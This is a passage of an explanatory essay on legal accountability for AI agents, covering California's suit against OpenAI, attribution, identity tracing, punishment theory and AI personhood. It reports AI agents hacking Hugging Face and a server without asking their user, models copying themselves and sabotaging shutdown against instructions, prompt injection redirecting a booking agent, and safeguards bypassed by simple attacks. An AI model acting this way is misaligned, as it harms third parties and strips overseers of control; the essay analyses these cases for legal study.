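Foreseeability is central to California's case against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety measures.

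The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and California left room to add up to 100 others. The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court had ruled on the claims when International Business Times UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* the day after the filing.

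An OpenAI spokesperson complained that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's public reply did not blame the agents. The complaint may be fair as to whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because the attack is harder to call a surprise if labs widely knew of the problem.

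Neither of California's claims requires proof that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. But the federal hacking law requires intentional access, and it is hard to prove that a company intended a break-in it didn't know about. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to address this problem. According to Dickinson Wright, companies that build or run AI agents could face both civil and criminal liability under the bill when those agents hack something. Congress had not passed it as of 9 November. Civil liability without intent is common, but criminal punishment for something nobody at the company meant or knew about is harder to justify, unless the company was reckless in deploying the agent.

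### "Solely responsible" in a contract

Legislators are trying to make AI companies answer for their agents, but some of those companies are using contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

A clause like this settles which of the two parties that signed it bears a loss. If the travel firm accepted those terms and then had to compensate the 40 travellers, it would have trouble recovering the money from the provider. The travellers signed nothing with the provider, so the clause doesn't stop them from suing the provider over a defective design, nor does it stop a regulator from acting. Courts may also be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that controlled the agent in practice. A large customer may be able to negotiate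 an indemnity instead, under which the provider pays for harm from the agent's unauthorised actions. A small travel firm will usually have to accept the standard terms, and could become a corporate version of the moral crumple zone.

The provider uses the word "solely" in these terms to exclude itself from liability, and the customer is the only other party that can pay. The firm could sign an identical clause for a spreadsheet, so the word has nothing to do with whether the agent is responsible.

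### Attribution without a person

Courts have so far found a responsible company without asking what kind of thing an AI agent is. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at a Stanford legal technology centre, think this can be a general method. In a white paper, which the law firm Jones Walker summarises on Mondaq, they call AI systems "phantom agents" because the systems affect people's legal rights but can't be legally responsible themselves.

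Gervais and Nay separate three matters that people often confuse when arguing about AI. Status is whether something is a legal person. Attribution is how courts assign an act or an intention to someone. Governance is the practical system of liability, regulation and insurance. Attribution doesn't require status. Courts infer intention from what people do, hold people to the ordinary meaning of their words, and treat a company as knowing what its employees know, none of which requires looking inside a mind. In the same way, a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional and attribute that conduct to the company behind the agent.

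They suggest five factors for deciding when to do this:

- how far the system went beyond what a human had told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where it was at work, for example in a high-risk setting or among vulnerable people

Suppose the airline's system refused to cancel the school trip, and the reservations agent found another way to do it. The second factor would then count towards treating the cancellation as deliberate rather than a slip, which would be useful in a lawsuit that depends on intention. It is less clear why conduct that is hard to explain should look more intentional, since a lift can also break down for reasons nobody understands. Opacity seems a better reason to make the company that chose the system prove that it was careful. The factors also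 give little help in deciding whether the intention belongs to the firm, the developer or the employee, which the parties often dispute.

A group at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, start from the owner instead. Their model is medieval English law on dogs and other animals, as described in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

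| | Someone is accountable | No one is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as an open model that thousands of people have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull, such as a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf, such as agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners are liable for what agents classed as Pomeranians or pit bulls do, and regulators watch the pit bulls more closely. The group wants rules that keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that list an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities. The travel firm's agent is probably a Pomeranian, although it can strand a school party.

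The comparison works well for explaining why an owner can be liable for an animal that makes its own choices. It works less well for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which the magazine classes as wolves. OpenAI built those agents and was running them on a test, so they were more like pit bulls that escaped from a badly fenced yard. An owner who loses control of an animal still owns it, and calling such agents wolves could give a careless owner an excuse. A dog also has a body that somebody can catch, with its tag attached. Anyone who copies an agent's files can leave the tag behind, so a digital tag is useful only if other systems reject agents without a valid one.

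Singapore's government convened lawyers and technologists to study how well existing private law would work for AI agents, and published their discussion paper in May 2026. A senior executive at the government's technology agency gives an example in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* A woman tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, leaking other people's personal information. Its written reasoning shows it would normally have checked with her first, but assumed she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

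A negligence claim depends on whether anyone owed the victims a duty of care, whether that party was careless, and whether the carelessness caused the loss. The company that trained the model has never heard of the people whose data leaked. The harm may have come from the woman's request, from a gap in the deployer's safety rules or from the model's training, and the evidence is in logs and code that the victims can't see. In an earlier Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate, and the court looked at what its programmer had intended. That made sense for a program that did exactly what its code required, but it is of limited help here because nobody programmed the assistant to hack a server.

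One solution would be to make certain companies pay for an agent's accidents whether or not they were careless. The executive objects that a company which tested its agent thoroughly would then be as liable as one that didn't, and so would have no reason to test. But a well-tested agent should cause fewer accidents, so a company that pays for every accident has a financial reason to test. The objection is stronger if the company that has to pay isn't the one able to prevent the harm. The discussion paper doesn't settle on one answer, and treats the problem as how to divide responsibility among developers, toolmakers, deployers and users.

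### Tracing an act to a principal

All three approaches depend on being able to connect an act to a person or company. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four identities that a computer system can record. At the travel firm they would look like this:

| Identity | What it picks out | At the travel firm | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights and architecture | The model that all three copies share | Which copy acted |
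| Agent | Instructions, tools and credentials | The reservations agent as the firm set it up | Whether planted text had redirected it |
| Workload | One running process | The process that sent the Garcia cancellation | Why it sent it |
| Delegated | Permission from a person or organisation | The employee's permission to cancel duplicates | Whether this booking was a duplicate |

Delegated identity matters most for liability, because it leads back to someone a court can reach. In a well-designed system, a local program verifies the process that sends the Garcia cancellation by checking details such as which software it is running, then issues it a short-lived certificate. The process also presents a token, a digital pass that names both the employee and the agent acting for the employee. The airline's server can record both names. If the travellers complain later, an investigator can follow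 the record from the process to the agent, then to the employee and the firm.

Many organisations don't keep records this good. In one survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 per cent treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6 per cent ran them on shared keys, which work like shared passwords. If the three copies and two clerks all used one key, the airline's log would show only that the travel firm had cancelled the bookings. The airline could hold the firm to the cancellations on that evidence, but the firm might never learn which copy or clerk sent them.

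Tracing also fails when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the reservations agent asks a hotel company's agent to change some rooms, and that agent passes part of the job to a payment company's agent, which cancels a whole group's stay. Each step is supposed to narrow the permission so that no agent can do more than the employee allowed. But Otsuka and colleagues found no standard ready for general use that lets the last company check the whole chain. The payment company can confirm that the request came from the hotel company's agent, but not that anyone at the travel firm permitted it.

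Even a complete chain can lead to the wrong person. If a traveller plants a comment that tricks the agent into cancelling a booking, the certificate is genuine and the token is valid, but the record leads to an employee who didn't ask for the cancellation. These systems authenticate the software that makes a request but can't verify that its principal wanted the request made. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes it harder to work out afterwards what happened, because a tool call carries no verifiable link to the permission that justified it.

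Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone won't close these gaps. Customers can often do without a perfect trace, as Moffatt did, because they know which company they dealt with. The people whose data leaked in the Singapore example need the trace most because they dealt with none of the companies involved, but the logs that could supply it belong to the companies they might sue.

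## Whether a sanction can reach the agent itself

Even if the logs show which copy cancelled the Garcia booking, someone would still have to decide what, if anything, to do to it. Courts fine companies because companies have money to lose and managers who want to keep it. Whether anyone could usefully punish a hosted agent depends on what punishment is for.

Philosophers of law usually name four purposes of punishment, and each requires something of the person punished. Deterrence discourages offences by threatening a penalty, so it works only on someone who expects to suffer the penalty and can change plans because of it. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, so the person who suffers must be the one who acted. Rehabilitation tries to reform offenders, so they must have lasting habits or attitudes that can change. Incapacitation prevents further offences, for example by locking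 up a burglar, so it fails if the wrong person is locked up. A clerk who commits fraud can meet all these requirements, because the same person who committed the fraud will remember the sentence.

### A body that keeps the lesson

Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, use these requirements to connect having a body with being accountable. They argue that all four purposes depend on "consequence reception", meaning that a sanction durably changes whatever produces the agent's future behaviour. Neither identifying the culprit nor sending it a complaint is enough. Pain helps produce such changes in animals, and Hu and Rong use "pain" for any signal that has this effect, whether or not it hurts.

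To receive consequences in this sense, an agent needs what they call a body, although it need not be biological or even have a physical location. This functional body has four features:

- a boundary, so that there is a definite thing for a sanction to affect
- a place where the consequences of its actions accumulate
- consolidation, which turns those consequences into lasting change
- later conduct that depends on that change

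They match the features to the purposes of punishment like this:

| Purpose | Boundary | Accumulation | Consolidation | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Rehabilitation | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Retribution | Needed | Needed | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Incapacitation | Needed | Needed | Weak is enough | Needed |

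This asks too much of incapacitation. A locked cell keeps a burglar out of other people's houses even if the burglar learns nothing there.

Hu and Rong also argue that an agent can know about a consequence without the knowledge affecting what it does. They cite the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test of risky choices. Patients with damage to part of the front of the brain could explain the rules and predict the outcomes, but they kept making harmful choices because they lacked the bodily signals that normally warn people against them. This is good evidence that people need more than knowledge to avoid harmful choices, but weaker evidence about language models, which make decisions differently.

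According to Hu and Rong, current agents lack all four features. They have no boundary, because people can talk a model out of its usual character, and in one set of tests simple attacks got past the safeguards of leading models every time. They have no place where consequences accumulate, because anyone with access can clear their context or move their memory to another agent. In one experiment, one open model copied itself in 50 per cent of trials and another in 90 per cent. They have no consolidation, because their weights stay fixed while they work. Their later conduct doesn't depend on punishment, because telling a model about its punishment only adds tokens to its context, and the effect disappears when someone removes those tokens.

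The argument about boundaries is the weakest of these. Con artists talk people into acting against their values, but nobody concludes that the victims have no boundaries. The argument about copying is much stronger, since a lesson that one copy learns doesn't change how the others act.

Putting the model in a robot would not let a sanction reach the model itself. If a court confiscated the hotel robot that crushed a guest's suitcase, the model could keep working through another robot. If the court left the robot where it was, the owner could install a different controller. As Hu and Rong put it, the shell's boundary surrounds the hardware and not the part that makes decisions.

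A physical body would matter more if the software couldn't leave it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed "mortal computation", which binds a program permanently to imperfect analogue hardware so that nobody can simply copy it. Hu and Rong reply that such a machine would still need a way to learn from what happened to it, and that engineers could train a second machine to imitate it.

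### Memory files and retraining

The claim that consequences have nowhere to accumulate fits a chatbot that forgets each conversation better than an agent with lasting memory. After the 40 cancellations, the travel firm could add an entry to its agent's memory file describing the mistake, with an instruction to check dates of birth. It could test the effect by running the agent on an old list with and without the entry. The agent's conduct comes from its weights and its context together, so an entry that stays in the context changes part of what produces the conduct, even though, as Hu and Rong would point out, the weights haven't changed.

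The lesson is still easily lost, because the firm can delete the entry, and a copy that starts without the file will be as careless as before. The entry would work just as well on an agent that had never cancelled anything, as a warning in a staff handbook works on new employees. It is therefore useful for preventing mistakes, but it is more like an instruction than a punishment.

Retraining lasts longer, because deleting a memory file won't undo it. The developer can turn the cancellations into training examples and adjust the weights until the model handles such bookings correctly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Google DeepMind, suggests that reform of this kind may be the most important function of sanctions on AI. Hu and Rong are less hopeful, because a copy of the old weights would lack the correction and later training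 could overwrite it. They cite research in which further training cut a model's scores on knowledge tests to as low as 26 per cent. But people relapse too, and retraining still corrects the agent even if the correction may not last.

It is harder to say who has learned it, because the three copies are no longer running. If the agent is the model, retraining reforms the agent that cancelled the bookings and also changes the agents of every other company that uses the same model. If each copy was a separate agent, retraining only produces better successors, much as a school might change its ethics course after a former pupil commits fraud. The difference needn't concern travellers who just want the mistakes to stop, but it should matter to anyone who wants retribution, because on the second view the copies that cancelled the bookings go unpunished.

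Incapacitation is much easier. The firm can withdraw the agent's permission to cancel bookings, and this works even if the agent learns nothing, as long as the firm finds every copy.

Hu and Rong think later systems could come closer to having a functional body. They cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found representations of emotion concepts inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence how often it cheats or attempts blackmail. A developer might connect sanctions to representations like these and let the model keep learning from the sanctions. The danger is that the developer would create something that suffers, just so that others could hold it accountable. Hu and Rong acknowledge this danger and say they are not arguing for building such systems.

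In the meantime, they would allow an agent to do high-stakes work only under a human principal who can intervene as fast as the agent acts, bears liability that matches that control, and can always shut the agent down. An employee with two minutes to check 6,000 cancellations would not qualify.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want fines to influence AI agents without waiting for models that learn differently. They distinguish thin identity, which ties each AI action to a human, as a good record ties the Garcia cancellation to the travel firm's owner, from thick identity. Thick identity picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

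Thin identity isn't enough, they argue, because people can't supervise everything their agents do. If a Wal-Mart employee murdered several people, it would be absurd to punish only Wal-Mart, since the employee could have prevented the deaths by not killing. But deterring AIs directly requires targeting the right ones.

Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and a court will have to punish both. So the law should count agents by their goals.

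Nobody can reliably identify the goals of a changing group of AIs, so Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form that would push the AIs to sort themselves into agents. This "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a legal person that humans own and AIs run. A public registry names its owners. An AI manager holds a private key, a secret code that signs the A-corp's actions, and can issue tokens with limited permissions to other AIs. One token might let its holder view bookings, and another might let it spend up to $100. The law would treat every signed action as the A-corp's own, so an A-corp couldn't defend itself by claiming that one of its AIs disobeyed.

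Suppose the travel firm puts its reservations agent in charge of an A-corp with $50,000 and a supply of computing time. The agent's goal is to keep the bookings in order, for which it needs money and, above all, the computing power to run. If the A-corp cancels valid bookings, the travellers can sue it and a court can take some of the money. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent wrong cancellations even if it doesn't care about travellers or the law.

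The manager also needs help, since one AI can do far less than a thousand working in parallel. But an AI with full control and different goals could spend everything on its own projects, or commit offences for which the A-corp would be liable. So the manager has a reason to share full control only with AIs it is confident share its goals, and to give the rest narrow tokens that expire. In one of the paper's examples, one copy of Claude wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. The first holds the key, so it might let the second only research cars to the airport.

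Some managers will trust the wrong AIs, and their A-corps will waste money, lose lawsuits and eventually run out of computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be the ones that pursue steady goals, even as the AIs inside them come and go. Each would then behave like a single agent that a fine can deter, and no court would have to decide how many AIs it contained.

### What a fine would change

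Hu and Rong agree that A-corps would largely solve the problem of identity, since an A-corp is hard to copy and expensive to abandon. But they doubt that the AIs inside would learn anything from a fine. When a court fines an A-corp, it loses money, but the weights of the AIs that made the decision stay the same.

This is a good objection to using fines to rehabilitate AIs, but not to using them to deter AIs, because a threat can work before anyone carries it out. Clerks who have never paid a fine avoid fraud partly because they know about the penalty. An AI manager that reads about damages for wrongful cancellations could add an extra check for the same reason. Whether it would is an empirical question. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation that shows language models responding to different legal penalties, but a model that avoids a simulated fine might treat a real one differently.

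Hu and Rong also object that bankruptcy removes bad A-corps without teaching the AIs that ran them. Arbel and colleagues partly answer this by proposing to train AIs as parts of A-corps and reward them according to how the whole A-corp behaves. That would change the AIs' weights, but it would leave most of the teaching to developers, who can retrain models without any A-corps. Bankruptcy also comes only after the damage, so it does little for the victims of an A-corp whose first serious mistake is a disaster.

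Finally, an AI might not care whether its A-corp survives. Some goals are "indexical", meaning that they are achieved only if the agent achieves them itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. An AI with goals like this might copy its weights elsewhere and leave the A-corp to pay the fine. Hu and Rong cite an experiment with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The most resistant did so up to 97 per cent of the time, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

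Arbel and colleagues reply that stolen weights are useless without computing power, and that those who sell it would prefer registered customers they can sue. The shutdown results slightly help their case, because an agent that tries hard to keep running has something to lose. But an agent that sabotages a shutdown might also hide money from a court or steal the computing power it can't buy.

The delay before a judgment is a bigger difficulty. The threat of a judgment in two years can't deter a copy whose only goal is to finish its list by noon. It can influence only a manager with lasting goals, which then has to control the short-lived copies through their tokens. So the proposal suits agents that run a business for years much better than agents started for one job.

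The human owners could also weaken the deterrent. Arbel and colleagues concede that if an AI's goals differ from its owner's, the owner might take all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. They suggest that owners may prefer to let a successful AI use some of the assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. The AI would then have something to lose, but only if its owner agreed to fund goals the owner didn't choose.

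Even if all this worked, the A-corp would not be solely responsible for its actions. Its owners would lose their investment, and a court could make them pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money or used it to hide fraud.

### Duties without the rest of personhood

A-corps are one version of a broader idea, that the law can give an AI some parts of personhood without the others. Leibo and colleagues describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies put together to solve practical problems. Property law already splits such bundles, for example when someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. Similarly, a court could have the power to sanction an AI that has no right to vote, without first settling whether the AI is conscious.

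They want this mainly because an agent may have no owner anyone can find. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would fail in this case, and also when an owner hides behind anonymous companies. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem, because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim.

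The comparison is helpful, but a ship can't copy itself. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent under sanction could clone itself and get new credentials, as dishonest directors close a company and reopen it under another name. They therefore suggest seizing the registration that would give the agent the right to do business. The companies that run the large models would check a list of sanctioned agents and refuse to serve them. This would work only if those companies cooperated and nobody offered an equally good model without the checks.

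*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes limited personhood using ordinary company law. An AI runs an operating company, which belongs to a holding company. A human controls the holding company and can veto decisions or shut the AI down. The operating company must publish quarterly reports, and certain violations automatically suspend its independence. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus. Half the net profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities, so the company would help fund a campaign to expand its own status.

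The best-known objection is that personhood for AI would protect the firms behind it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued this in 2017, when the European Parliament was considering a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots. A firm could put its agent in a separate company with hardly any money, so victims who won their cases would collect nothing.

Brensing answers that the holding company would keep ultimate liability, and rightly adds that victims would know whom to sue without tracing the harm through developers and suppliers. But Brensing also relies on courts to "pierce the veil", which means ignoring the separation between a company and its owners, and courts usually do this only when someone has abused that separation. An honest operating company with no money could still leave its victims unpaid. The 40 travellers can already sue the travel firm that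 sold them their trips, so they would be worse off if they could sue only the agent's company.

Requiring capital or insurance would meet much of this objection. Leibo and colleagues draw on Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a separate fund for business, called a *peculium*, and was liable only up to its value. They suggest that AI agents could likewise have to register capital or insurance. How well this protects victims depends on the amount. A $1,000 fund would protect the firm instead, while a $1 million fund would probably cover every stranded traveller.

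### The wish to punish a machine

Many people want to punish machines even though they expect punishment to achieve little. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 3,315 US residents, conducted through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The culprit was an AI program, a robot or a person, either under human supervision or fully autonomous.

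On a scale from 0 to 3, participants gave the machines an average of 1.42 for how much they deserved punishment, compared with 2.41 for the humans. They gave the machines only 0.54 for awareness of what they were doing. On a separate scale from −2 to 2, they tended to deny that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89). Reform was the only purpose they thought punishment might serve (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay a fine. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to match the US population, gave similar results.

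These answers date from before hosted agents were in common use, and the stories were short, so the exact numbers may not hold today. The philosopher John Danaher had predicted something like this contradiction in 2016, when he described a "retribution gap" between people's desire to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves it. But participants thought that the manufacturers, supervisors and others involved were responsible and deserved punishment, as well as the machines.

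In 2025 Leibo and colleagues included this desire among the reasons for sanctioning AI, drawing on the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's argument that punishing a robot can satisfy a victim's psychological need for justice. A sanction could satisfy that need without reaching the agent in any of the ways that Hu and Rong require. If the travel firm publicly deleted its agent, some of the stranded travellers might feel better, but deleting the session logs as well would destroy evidence they need against the firm.
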